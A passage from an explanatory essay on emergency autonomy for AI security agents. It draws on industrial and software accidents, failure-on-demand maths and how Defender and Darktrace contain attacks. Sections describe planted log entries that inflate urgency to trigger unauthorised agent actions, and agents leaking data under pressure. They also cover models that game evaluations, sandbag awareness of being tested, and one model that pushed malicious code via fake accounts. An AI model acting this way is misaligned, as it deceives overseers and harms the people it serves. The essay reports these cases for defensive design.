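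The wording of the emails may not have helped. Anyone who remembered Power Peg could have read "disabled" as good news.

Removing the new code made things worse at Knight, although undoing a recent change is usually a sensible first response to a software fault. The earlier software had been safe only while no orders carried the flag. Customers' orders now carried it, and only the new code kept them from starting Power Peg. Knight could have stopped the trading by disconnecting the servers from the market, but its technical staff had no clear guidance on when to do so.

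Nothing stopped the trading automatically, either. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to any control that could block orders. Knight's main monitoring tool sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

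### Five mechanisms

The two accidents suggest five ways a system that people believe is off, or safely restrained, can start acting. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Mechanism | In the accidents | In a company's security agent |
|---|---|---|
| One command with two meanings | "Ready" meant "prepare" to the director and "fire" to a battery with a target | A manager releases the agent's credentials as a precaution while an alert is waiting |
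| A reused trigger | Knight's new code used Power Peg's flag | A new label for urgent tickets matches an old rule that disconnects a whole office |
| A false alarm | Interference looked like a ballistic missile | A backup program looks like ransomware encrypting files |
| A default that drifts | Patriot's automatic mode went from forbidden to normal | Staff leave emergency mode on after an incident because it saves them work |
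| An off state held by a single barrier | Only standby restrained the Patriot launchers, and only the new code kept Power Peg off | One setting separates recommending from acting |

The mechanisms are most dangerous in combination. The harm at Knight required both the reused flag and the failure to install the new code on one of the eight servers. The false track would probably not have led to a shot if the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, which requires an operator to authorise firing.

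Having only one barrier matters most, because it let the other mistakes take effect. In both cases, people removed the barrier on purpose while trying to make things safer, without realising what it was holding back. The director wanted to be ready for an attack, and Knight's staff wanted to undo a faulty update.

A second barrier helps only if no single action removes both. Suppose the security agent needs both a credential and an "emergency" setting before it can disconnect laptops. If one button releases the credential and changes the setting, the company has only one barrier.

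### Can false urgency set off an AI agent?

Knight's flag had a fixed effect. An AI agent also reads emails, web pages and log entries, many of which outsiders can write, and these can affect the urgency it assigns to a situation.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, offers a theory of how this could happen. It concerns proactive agents, which decide for themselves when something needs doing. Such an agent has standing commitments, such as protecting a network. For each one it works out a level of readiness, meaning how strongly the situation calls for that commitment now, and compares it with a threshold:

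*consider acting if readiness > threshold*

The threshold for acting rises when an action would be risky or the agent is uncertain. It falls when the matter seems urgent or waiting could cause harm. Similarly, people will break a window to rescue someone from a fire but not to fetch their keys. Ferreira points out that attackers can lower the threshold with text that exaggerates the urgency.

Teaching the agent to ignore strangers' orders doesn't fully solve the problem. In Ferreira's scheme, the agent treats a message as an instruction only if it comes from an authenticated person with authority, and treats everything else as evidence. But that evidence, including strangers' messages, still affects how urgent the agent thinks the situation is.

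Suppose the agent's readiness to disconnect a server is 0.5 and its threshold is 0.7, so it does nothing. An intruder then plants a log entry suggesting that encryption will begin in two minutes. The entry contains no order for the agent to refuse. If the agent believes it, the threshold might fall to 0.4, and the agent would start considering whether to disconnect the server. In Ferreira's equations, the same judgement of urgency also affects readiness, so the false entry could raise readiness too.

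An agent that passes the threshold may still decide to wait, and Ferreira requires limits outside the model that block forbidden actions however urgent the situation seems. This protection is weaker for autonomy held in reserve if the agent itself can declare the emergency, because the same false message could then make it more likely to act and also give it permission.

Ferreira's paper contains no experiments. The evidence from elsewhere is mixed.

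The clearest supporting measurement comes from *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), which tested agents on websites built with manipulative design. In 80 of the tasks, the sites used false time pressure, such as countdown timers and limited-availability messages. This pressure steered agents to the outcome the site was designed to produce in 50% to 87.5% of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 22.7% for people. The agents never reached that outcome on versions of the sites without the manipulation.

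So the false pressure did change what the agents did. But they were 2025 models doing mostly everyday web tasks such as shopping and booking, and they already had permission to act. Making the wrong purchase under pressure is quite different from acting when the system is meant to be off.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) saw something closer to an unauthorised action. They gave agents real email accounts and let twenty researchers try to mislead them for two weeks. One researcher asked an agent he did not own for a list of emails, saying that time was running out. The agent gave him 124 records and later the text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him. This is an anecdote, and nobody tried the same request without the urgency, so the agent might have complied anyway.

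*ContextLure* (Han, Sun et al., 2026) found that adding time pressure to malicious messages raised the rate of unauthorised actions by about 15 percentage points on one benchmark, while two other framings barely changed it. However, unlike the comparison messages, the urgent ones also used details from the user's earlier conversations, so urgency may not account for the whole increase.

In 180 tests of AI email assistants, *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) found that phishing emails using urgency or scarcity were somewhat less likely to get past the assistant, and less likely to make it comply. Emails that posed as a continuation of existing work succeeded more often.

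The researchers then rewrote one set of attack emails to rely on authority and urgency. Before the change, Gemini 3.5 Flash had caught about two-thirds of the emails and GPT-5.4 a quarter. Afterwards, both caught all of them and complied with none. The batches were small, but the result suggests that urgency doesn't always make agents careless.

Newer models may have learned to distrust urgent emails. Another possibility is that urgency works when it seems to fit its setting. A stranger's email demanding immediate action looks like a scam, while a countdown on a booking page looks normal.

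If the second explanation is right, a security agent is at a disadvantage, because its alert feed is meant for urgent messages and urgency there gives it little reason for suspicion. The results on phishing may therefore make emergency systems seem safer than they are.

### Which mechanisms have appeared in AI agents?

The evidence is strongest for false alarms. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks on agents that manage computer systems. The attackers sent requests that left misleading entries in the monitoring data, and the agents responded by compromising the systems they managed. Cleaning the data before the agents saw it blocked these attacks without hurting normal performance.

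Another defence is to compare several kinds of monitoring data before acting. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes such a check but warns that related sensors can give readings that match but are wrong.

There is also evidence that the same words can affect an agent differently depending on where they seem to come from. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) tested agents in simulated life-support settings. In one scenario, Grok 4.7 carried out the harmful action in all six runs when the message came through a channel labelled as trusted, but in none of six when the same message was labelled as coming from a peer.

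This differs somewhat from the Patriot problem, in which a well-meaning commander misunderstood his own order. But in that scenario the channel's label decided the outcome, so an attacker who could write to the trusted channel would have faced few other obstacles.

In the live experiment by Shapira and colleagues, an agent refused to give a non-owner the social security number in an email, but when asked to forward the whole email, it did so with the number included. The only barrier was the agent's judgement about the request, which was weak enough for a different wording to bypass.

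The evidence on drifting defaults is less direct. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, which is a drift in how people use agents. Shapira and colleagues also saw agents make temporary work permanent. When asked to keep an eye on one file, an agent started two background programs with no stopping point and reported that the setup was complete. Both findings make it plausible that an emergency mode would stay on after the emergency ended, though neither involved such a mode.

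The concern that a reused trigger could activate an AI agent is still an inference from Knight, but it seems reasonable because an agent's triggers can be ordinary words. If an agent's standing instructions tell it to isolate the network when someone declares "code red", and the facilities team later adopts the same phrase for fire drills, the company will have repeated Knight's mistake without changing any code.

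## Why does reserve autonomy fail when it is finally switched on?

Patriot and Power Peg acted when nobody meant them to. A reserve system can also fail to work when it is needed, and that kind of failure is harder to notice in advance. If software that runs all day breaks, somebody usually complains within hours. But if the security agent's emergency credentials expire in March and the company next declares an emergency in November, it discovers the fault eight months late, during an attack.

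### How likely is a hidden fault?

Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of *r* per year, and the company tests the whole system every *T* years and repairs whatever it finds. Right after a test, the chance that the system is broken is zero. It then climbs almost in a straight line, reaching about *rT* just before the next test. An emergency can come at any point in between, so the average chance of failure on demand is half of that:

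*average chance of failure on demand ≈ rT/2*

If a fault arises once every five years on average, *r* is 0.2. The average chance that the system is broken is then about 10% with yearly tests and about 0.8% with monthly tests. If nobody tests the system for seven years, as happened with Knight's Power Peg after its counter was moved, the chance that it is broken by the end is 1 − e^(−1.4), or about 75%.

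The formula comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that covers equipment such as emergency shutdown valves. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes it from the standard IEC 61508 in *Partial Proof Testing Example*. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that the result is also the share of time the system is down. At 10%, the company has no working reserve for about 36 days a year but believes it does.

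The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Faults arise at a constant rate, however old the system is.
- Every test finds every fault, repairs are quick, and the system is as good as new afterwards.
- Emergencies are rare, at most about one a year.
- *rT* is small. With seven years between tests, the formula gives an average of 70%, while the exact average is about 46%.

The weakest assumption is probably that tests find every fault. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call it too optimistic for many applications, because deliberately upsetting a running process to test its safety system is often infeasible or even dangerous.

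HSE uses a valve with made-up failure rates to show how incomplete testing affects the chance of failure on demand. If the plant's only test is a full one every four years, the chance is 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months cuts this to 1.5%. But even hourly partial tests would cut it only to 1.4%, because the remaining risk comes from faults that partial tests can't find.

Shadow mode is also a partial test, because it constantly tests the agent's ability to detect and understand an attack but not the emergency credentials or the disconnection itself. Suppose half of the agent's 0.2 faults a year arise in the parts that shadow mode tests, and the company tests the other parts once a year. Shadow mode then lowers the chance of failure on demand from 10% to 5%, and running it for longer won't lower that chance further.

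A spare copy of the agent would help less than one might expect, because two copies of the same program have the same bugs and may well depend on the same expired password. If the copies failed independently and either could do the job, both would be broken only about 1.3% of the time with yearly tests, but shared failures make that figure higher. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example with three devices, two of which must work. Even if only 10% of failures affect all three at once, those failures account for about 87% of the total risk.

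It is also unclear whether the formula suits software. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* describes it as mainly meant for hardware, and models software as having the same chance of failure each time someone calls on it, regardless of age. An AI reserve needs both models. Some faults build up over time, as passwords expire and colleagues rename servers. But a bug in the code has been there since somebody wrote it, and causes trouble only when a particular input arrives. Repeating a test that lacks that input will never find the bug, so the company has to vary the test.

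### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Cloudflare (2025) describes in detail how one of its emergency controls caused an outage.

Cloudflare engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The company's filter holds the contents of each web request in memory during inspection, and the engineers were raising the size limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. While releasing this change gradually, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool just then, so they turned it off.

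The filter works through lists of rules. Most rules do something simple, such as blocking or logging a request, but an "execute" rule runs a second list of rules. The testing tool used an "execute" rule to try out new rules before Cloudflare released them to customers, which is close to shadow mode.

To turn the tool off, the engineers used a kill switch that Cloudflare had built for quickly disabling faulty rules. It had worked several times before, and they followed the written procedure, but nobody had ever used it on an "execute" rule.

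The kill switch correctly skipped the rule. But because the rule was of the "execute" type, a later piece of code tried to fetch the results from the second list. There were none, since the rule hadn't run. This mistake had been in the code for many years. It caused the program to fail, and visitors got an error message instead of the website.

Unlike the change to the size limit, the kill switch went out through a system that updates every server within seconds. The failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident after three minutes, and reversing the change took another 21. Servers running a newer version of the software, rewritten in a stricter programming language, didn't have the problem.

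A kill switch has the same weakness as reserve autonomy, even though it doesn't act autonomously, because people use it rarely and usually in a hurry. Each earlier successful use had tested the switch only on the types of rule involved at the time.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike updates its security software by two routes. New versions of the program go through lengthy testing. CrowdStrike sends lists of suspicious behaviour to look for by a faster route, so that it can respond to new attacks without changing the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces a mass crash of Windows computers to the faster route.

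In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new kind of pattern with 21 fields to compare against what was happening on a computer. The program mistakenly supplied only 20 values. The error did no harm at first because every pattern had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed the missing value.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a pattern with a specific requirement in field 21. The program tried to read a 21st value, ran past the end of the list into memory it couldn't read, and crashed Windows. Ten days later, CrowdStrike said about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

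CrowdStrike's new kind of pattern had passed 12 automated test cases and a stress test and had worked in several real releases, all with a wildcard in field 21. A separate program checked the faulty update before release, but it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

The 12 test cases could have run every hour without finding the fault. A company has a similar problem if it practises each month by having the agent disconnect the same spare laptop. The company learns that the agent can disconnect that laptop, but not whether it can disconnect a server, or 40 laptops at once.

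Both companies also put fewer checks on their fast route than on their ordinary one, which is understandable because checks take time. But people usually turn to a fast route under pressure, when they are less likely to catch a mistake themselves.

### Making the fast route safer

CrowdStrike's fixes included testing every field with something other than a wildcard and running each new pattern in the real program before release. It also began releasing fast updates in stages, first to a small group of computers and then to larger ones, pausing after each stage to check for problems. Customers can now choose when they receive these updates.

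Cloudflare completed a larger repair programme in 2026, after this outage and a longer one on 18 November 2025. It now releases most configuration changes gradually, and a monitoring system reverses them automatically if errors rise. If a server receives a configuration it can't read, it keeps using the last one that worked. Where that isn't possible, engineers have decided in advance whether the server should let traffic through with reduced functions or stop it. Cloudflare says the programme would have prevented both outages.

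That seems plausible for the December outage, since alerts fired within about three minutes. If the engineers had applied the kill switch to 1% of servers and waited five minutes, they would have disrupted about 0.3% of traffic instead of 28%, as long as the alerts could still detect errors from so few servers. The wait would have delayed the security fix by five minutes.

A security agent can also act in stages. It could disconnect one laptop, check that the laptop is offline and that nothing else has broken, and then move on to the others. In the worked example, pre-authorising the disconnection left 13 minutes to spare, which is plenty for a two-minute check. A 27-second breakout is too fast for that, so the company has to do its checking beforehand, through drills.

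Cloudflare's programme also dealt with the risk that an outage of its network could lock engineers out of the tools they need to repair it, because the company protects its internal systems with its own products. Drills are well suited to finding this kind of problem. Only a handful of people could use the existing break-glass access, and it gave them few tools. Cloudflare built backup access for 18 key services, practised using it with small teams, and then held a drill with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026. It hasn't published how many of the backup routes worked the first time, so the drill shows that Cloudflare took the problem seriously but not how well prepared its staff were.

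The company with the security agent could easily have the same circular dependency. Suppose the vault that holds the agent's emergency credentials checks identities against the main staff directory. If ransomware takes down the directory, nobody can open the vault. A drill run while the network is working normally would not reveal this, so at least some drills should run with the directory switched off.

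### Can a test cause the accident?

People who have to approve a drill sometimes worry that it will do damage, and a drill at Knight Capital did. In October 2011, ten months before the Power Peg accident, Knight ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery using test data. When trading opened on Monday, one trading desk was still using that data to generate automatic price quotes. According to the SEC, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

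The failure occurred during the return to normal after the test. In the formula's terms, the system was worse than new. If every test has some chance of leaving a fault behind, then beyond a certain frequency, additional tests do more harm than good.

This is a reason to end tests more carefully, but hardly a reason to stop running them. Knight lost $460 million in 2012 because of code it had altered and never retested, about 60 times what it lost in the test accident. But two accidents at one company can't show whether testing or not testing is riskier in general.

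Knight responded to the 2011 loss by limiting the quoting system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade went through, and adding a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. The SEC criticised these changes as too narrow because Knight had no way to check whether its systems were relying on stale data and didn't broadly consider whether a different system could also send bad orders.

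For a security agent, the equivalent mistake would be leaving its emergency credentials active after a drill. To prevent this, the credentials could expire automatically after an hour, and someone who wasn't involved in the drill could then confirm that a disconnection command from the agent fails.

### A dormant function that works

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System intervenes on very few flights but has worked when pilots needed it. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the system, which the company developed with NASA and a US Air Force laboratory. It continuously compares the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it takes over at the last instant, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. The pilot doesn't need to act, but can override the system.

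Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Often the pilot has passed out from the forces of a tight turn or has lost track of which way is up. Popular Science describes a pilot who lost consciousness over Nevada and survived because the aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system engaged at about 2,600 feet. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of these deaths.

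The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to the latest count. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch gave these totals in December 2026 when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The same totals appear on a Lockheed Martin web page that still refers to 2020 as the future, so the true number may well be higher. The US Navy also plans to install the system on two aircraft types, according to Aviation Week.

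Auto GCAS is fixed automation, because it has only one manoeuvre, and it is armed throughout the flight. Several features of its design probably help to explain why it works:

- **It runs all the time.** The parts that sense and predict get exercise on every flight, so a fault in them is less likely to stay hidden. Technicians also service its components, as photographs in the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) show.
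- **It can do only one thing.** Engineers could test that one manoeuvre thoroughly, and they spent about five years on flight tests before the system entered service in 2014.
- **It acts as late as possible.** A pilot who was in control would normally have pulled up by then, so the system rarely has reason to interrupt one.
- **Nobody has to activate it.** An unconscious pilot couldn't.

The count of saves leaves out the times when the system failed or stepped in needlessly, so that count alone can't show how reliable the system is.

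A security agent could copy much of this design. It can run continuously in shadow mode and have only a few emergency actions. Those actions can use the same commands that analysts use during the day, as Defender's did at QNET, so that ordinary work tests them.

It is harder for a ransomware defense to wait until the last instant, as Auto GCAS does. Auto GCAS can calculate when a crash will become unavoidable because the terrain is mapped and doesn't move. A ransomware intruder tries to look like an ordinary employee, and no one can calculate when the encryption will start.

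### Why drills can mislead with AI agents

Passing a drill is weaker evidence for an AI agent than for Auto GCAS, which has a single response to a single danger. An agent chooses its response based on what it reads, and a real attack will contain things the drill's planners didn't anticipate.

Shadow mode also doesn't test how the agent responds to the effects of its own choices, because those choices aren't carried out. Suppose the agent recommends disconnecting a laptop and nobody does so. The alerts keep coming, and the intruder carries on. In a real emergency, the laptop would go offline, the intruder might switch to another machine, and the laptop's owner might ring the help desk. The agent would then have to decide what to do next, and it may never have faced that decision in shadow mode, even if it had made the first one well a thousand times.

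An agent can also pass a drill for the wrong reason. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. A model can appear to complete a difficult task when it has exploited a weakness in the test. In a security drill, the agent might find the "infected" laptop quickly because it is the same laptop as last month, or because the harmless file standing in for malware has "drill" in its name.

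#### Model updates

A drill tests the model version running that day. Later versions can behave quite differently, as a small experiment on two of Anthropic's models suggests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

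| Model | Took the shortcut without the sentence | Took it with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The sentence barely changed the older model's rate but cut the newer one's by about four-fifths. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, a company that had drilled its agent with Fable 5.1 and then moved to Fable 5.2 would have learned little from that drill about how the new version reacts to being in one.

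Each update could introduce many new faults at once, so a fixed schedule is a poor guide to when to test. If the supplier updates the model every two months and the company holds one drill a year, the version used in the next emergency will usually be one the company has never tested in a drill.

#### Models that suspect a test

The Fable 5.2 result also suggests that a model may behave better when it believes it is in a test. A company could then see careful behaviour in every drill and worse behaviour in a real emergency.

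Test awareness seems to be increasing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audits, which use tools for reading a model's internal state. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. For three earlier models, the share was 32% to 36%. Anthropic said little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which is what someone planning a drill would most need to know.

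Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. *where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts this case and adds that a later model, Mythos, sometimes recognised tests and changed its behaviour without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

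A company therefore can't settle the matter by reading what its agent wrote during a drill. UK AISI, which tests models before their release, warns more broadly in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers anticipated.

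#### Mistaking an emergency for a drill

Models also make the reverse mistake. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. This belief can't be the whole explanation, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers saw similar results in models from other companies.

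Newer models behaved better in this scenario. But Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Frequent drills could make this mistake more likely. If a company holds a drill every month and has one real emergency a year, 12 out of 13 alarms are drills. An agent with access to past records could assume that every alarm was a drill and be right about 92% of the time. During the real attack, it might then disconnect a hospital's patient monitors, believing that nobody was attached to them.

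#### More informative drills

The company could measure the problem by repeating peralice's comparison with the security agent. It would run the same drill many times and tell the agent that it was a drill in only half of the runs. A large difference in behaviour between the two sets of runs would be a clear warning, but a small one would be less informative, because the agent might have recognised the drill in every run.

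The company could also practise on real but minor incidents. When an ordinary laptop picks up common malware during working hours, the agent could disconnect it using its emergency credentials while an analyst watches. Because the incident is real, there is no simulation for the agent to detect, and the exercise also tests the credentials and commands that shadow mode leaves out. Disconnecting one laptop is much easier than containing ransomware that is spreading across the network at night, so the company would still need simulated drills for that. It would also have to repeat both exercises after each model update, before allowing the new version to use the emergency credentials unattended.

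## How do emergency modes work in cybersecurity?

Microsoft's Defender and Darktrace's response tool already work on real networks in roughly the way the invented security agent works at night. Defender isolated QNET's computer using a feature Microsoft calls "automatic attack disruption". This feature monitors at all times and starts acting when it classifies activity as an attack in progress, so the software itself determines when there is an emergency.

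### A stolen account, day by day

Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on a large educational institution that had a couple of thousand devices. The attacker already controlled a domain administrator's account, which can change almost anything on a Windows network, and was working from a computer that Microsoft Defender didn't manage. Nobody knows how the attacker gained this access.

The list below follows the first two days. Microsoft's documentation supplies the steps that the case study skips.

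1. On day one the attacker mapped the network and tried to guess passwords. Defender detected this and raised alerts.
2. Defender joins related alerts from computers, email and accounts into one incident. It acts only if the detectors behind them are reliable enough, which Microsoft puts at 99% or better.
3. Defender can take only the actions on Microsoft's list, and it leaves alone whatever the customer has excluded.
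4. On day two the attacker stole more passwords and began moving between machines. Defender acted against five accounts, which blocked thousands of attempts to log in or reach other systems.
5. Defender puts a banner on the incident's page and labels each account or device it has restricted. Staff who subscribe also get an email, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*.
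6. When staff have finished investigating, they can release a device or re-enable an account with a click.

The 99% in step 2 is a detector's track record across Microsoft's customers, not the probability that this particular account is compromised. It also doesn't depend on how much trouble a mistake would cause.

Defender can restrict an account by disabling it in the organisation's directory or by containing it. Containment leaves the directory unchanged and instead makes every computer running Defender block the account. It is the gentler option, but it has no effect on computers without Defender.

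The attacker still had other administrator accounts and came back on day five. The attacker used Group Policy, the Windows feature that lets administrators send settings to every computer at once, to switch off Defender's protections. Defender paused new Group Policy changes on the devices the attacker could reach, which kept the harmful settings off about 85% of them. About ten minutes later the attacker sent out ransomware through Group Policy, and it encrypted no machines. The attacker also sent ransomware directly over file sharing, and some of it got through before Defender restricted more than a dozen further accounts and devices.

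Microsoft says the attacker failed to encrypt about 97% of the devices it targeted for encryption. If these are the 700 devices Microsoft counts as saved, the attacker encrypted about 20.

The pause on Group Policy shows why an emergency mode is useful. Administrators need Group Policy for ordinary work, so they couldn't leave the pause on permanently. Ten minutes would also have been very little time to get a person's approval.

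The response looks less impressive over the three days in between, because Defender had slowed the attacker on day two without removing them, and Microsoft doesn't say what the institution's staff did before day five. Automatic containment gives staff more time to remove an attacker, but they still have to do it.

### Fixed playbooks and software that chooses

Cisco's *Darktrace /NETWORK* documents a short playbook for quarantining a device, which a person starts from a menu. The playbook looks up the device by name or address and stops if there is no match. Otherwise, it sends Darktrace a quarantine request. Other playbooks start automatically when an alert arrives. Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* describes one of these, with a checkbox that makes it wait for an administrator's approval.

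Staff can read a playbook and test every step in advance, which helps when an incident happens in the middle of the night. But Cisco's steps are the same for a receptionist's laptop and the payroll server, so whoever starts the playbook has to know the difference between them.

Defender chooses which playbook to run. At QNET, it found malicious code running on one computer and no sign that the attacker was moving elsewhere, and Microsoft says that is why Defender chose to isolate the computer. At the educational institution, the main problem was stolen accounts, and isolating one computer would have left the attacker free to use those accounts from another.

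Defender uses decision trees, neural networks and small language models to recognise attacks and select a response from a short list. An agent built on a large language model could instead write commands that nobody had listed or rehearsed, unless its owner prevented it.

Microsoft's newest addition, vulnerability shielding, comes very close to the textbook definition of an emergency mode. Released in preview in November 2026, it protects machines that have a known flaw until someone installs the patch, for example by blocking the network route an attacker would use to reach the flaw. According to Microsoft's *defender news* (2026), an AI agent normally proposes these restrictions, simulates them against 90 days of real activity to show what they would disrupt, and waits for approval. During an attack, Defender applies them without waiting for approval.

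Microsoft mentions the simulation only for plans that a person will approve. During an attack, Defender instead uses what it has learned about which connections are normal and tries not to block them. That is sensible if there is no time for a more thorough check, but it means that restrictions nobody reviews may also be checked less thoroughly.

### Defender and Darktrace compared

Darktrace's tool, also sold as Antigena and RESPOND, learns what is normal for each device and user and reacts to departures from that, so it doesn't need prior examples of an attack. Customers can run it in human confirmation mode, where a person must approve each action, or let it act alone.

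| | Defender | Darktrace |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Linked alerts that together indicate an attack | Behaviour that is unusual for that device or user |
| Permitted actions | Isolate a device, contain or disable an account, block an address, pause Group Policy changes | Block particular connections, block all of a device's outgoing traffic, quarantine a device, log out or disable an account |
| Approval | Not needed by default | Needed for every action in human confirmation mode |
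| Exclusions | Chosen accounts, groups of devices and addresses | Customers set where, when and how far it may act |
| Time limit | Isolation ends automatically | Ten minutes to two days in published examples |
| Undo | Staff release the device or account | Staff cancel the quarantine |

Darktrace's tool usually begins with a small action. In a case the company described in 2019, the tool recommended blocking a single address and port after a suspicious download, which would have left the device's other connections alone. But it was in human confirmation mode and nobody approved the block. The device contacted the same address again, and the tool recommended a stronger response. So waiting delays the response and also means that the person who finally looks at the request has to approve something more disruptive than the action they missed.

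IT Brief New Zealand reports that many organisations start in human confirmation mode to see what the tool would do. In *4 Ways to Handle AI Decision-Making in Cybersecurity* (Dark Reading, 2023), Darktrace vice-president Dan Fein describes a halfway setting, in which the software handles most cases itself but requires human confirmation for exceptions that people have defined. This would suit the invented company quite well, since the software could act alone on laptops and require confirmation for servers. Fein also advises staff to be cautious about overriding the AI's recommendation without careful review, but approving a recommendation deserves at least as much care.

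Automatic attack disruption in Microsoft Defender is harder to keep switched off until an emergency. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against excluding any assets. A customer who wants to turn the whole function off has to open a support case and give a reason.

### How long should containment last?

Making blocks expire limits the damage from mistakes, since a wrongly blocked machine regains access even if nobody notices the error, but it also lets a real intruder back in.

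The Darktrace customer whose staff were away in the early morning shows how tricky this is. In autonomous mode, the tool would have blocked the machine's outgoing connections for an hour. Darktrace argues that this would have given the security team time to get back online. But a single block would have ended at 7:36, 78 minutes before staff quarantined the machine at 8:54. The tool might well have renewed the block if the machine had misbehaved again, and a block might have prompted staff to act sooner.

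Other published time limits vary widely. In one case Darktrace blocked a device's outgoing traffic for ten minutes, which gave a team already at work enough time to find an employee's personal computer on the company network. Cisco's playbook sets the quarantine to two days by default, which can still be too short over a weekend. A quarantine that starts at six on Friday evening ends at six on Sunday evening, while the office is still empty.

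A better rule would tie the limit to working hours, for example by keeping a laptop offline until two hours after the next shift begins. A server the business can't do without would need a shorter limit and someone on call.

### Sorting actions before the emergency

A company can't sensibly pre-authorise "containment" as a whole, because the word covers actions with very different consequences. *Governing Autonomous Response*, a training page from the security company Vijilan, recommends having the system only propose actions at first, measuring how good the proposals are, and then automating the narrowest and most reversible actions.

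The table applies that advice. The settings in the last column are suggestions for the invented company.

| Action | What it affects | How to undo it | What a mistake costs | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one session | One connection | The user logs in again | A few minutes' work | Automatic at any hour |
| Isolate a computer | One machine and whatever depends on it | Staff release it | Perhaps an hour's work for a laptop, far more for a server | Automatic for laptops in an emergency |
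| Pause Group Policy | Hundreds of machines | Staff lift the pause | Late updates, possibly including security fixes | Automatic in an emergency, for a few hours |
| Disable an administrator | One account and everything it manages | Another administrator re-enables it | The people fighting the attack lose access | Automatic only while another administrator can still log in |
| Shut a plant network | A whole site | Staff restart the network, then the plant | Lost production, damage, perhaps injuries | A person decides |

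Blocking a session and disabling an administrator's account each take one click to undo, but someone must still have the authority to make that click. If the software disables the account of the only person who can re-enable accounts, the action is irreversible in practice.

Microsoft Defender takes extra care with systems such as domain controllers, the servers that check everyone's passwords (Fenigshtein, 2025, *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*). Cutting off a domain controller completely could stop the whole organisation from logging in, so Defender uses more specific blocks that aim to stop an attack from spreading while ordinary work continues.

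Plants are the hardest case. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) argue that energy networks need automated containment because even seconds of disruption can cause outages and safety hazards. That is a fair reason to respond quickly, but also a reason against any response that would itself cause disruption. An agent could cut the link between the office network and the plant while leaving the plant running. Whether that is safe depends on what the plant receives over the link, so an engineer has to decide beforehand.

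The software's accuracy matters more as the stakes rise. At 99% precision, it takes one mistaken action for every 99 correct ones. If a needless plant shutdown costs $10 million, automatic shutdown pays for itself once each correct shutdown saves about $101,000 on average. At 90% precision, each correct shutdown has to save about $1.1 million. Even a very expensive action can therefore be worth automating at 99% precision, but the company has to check whether that figure holds for its own plant. It shouldn't rely on Defender's figure, because at the time of the QNET case Defender could isolate only workstations.

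### How accurate and how fast are these products?

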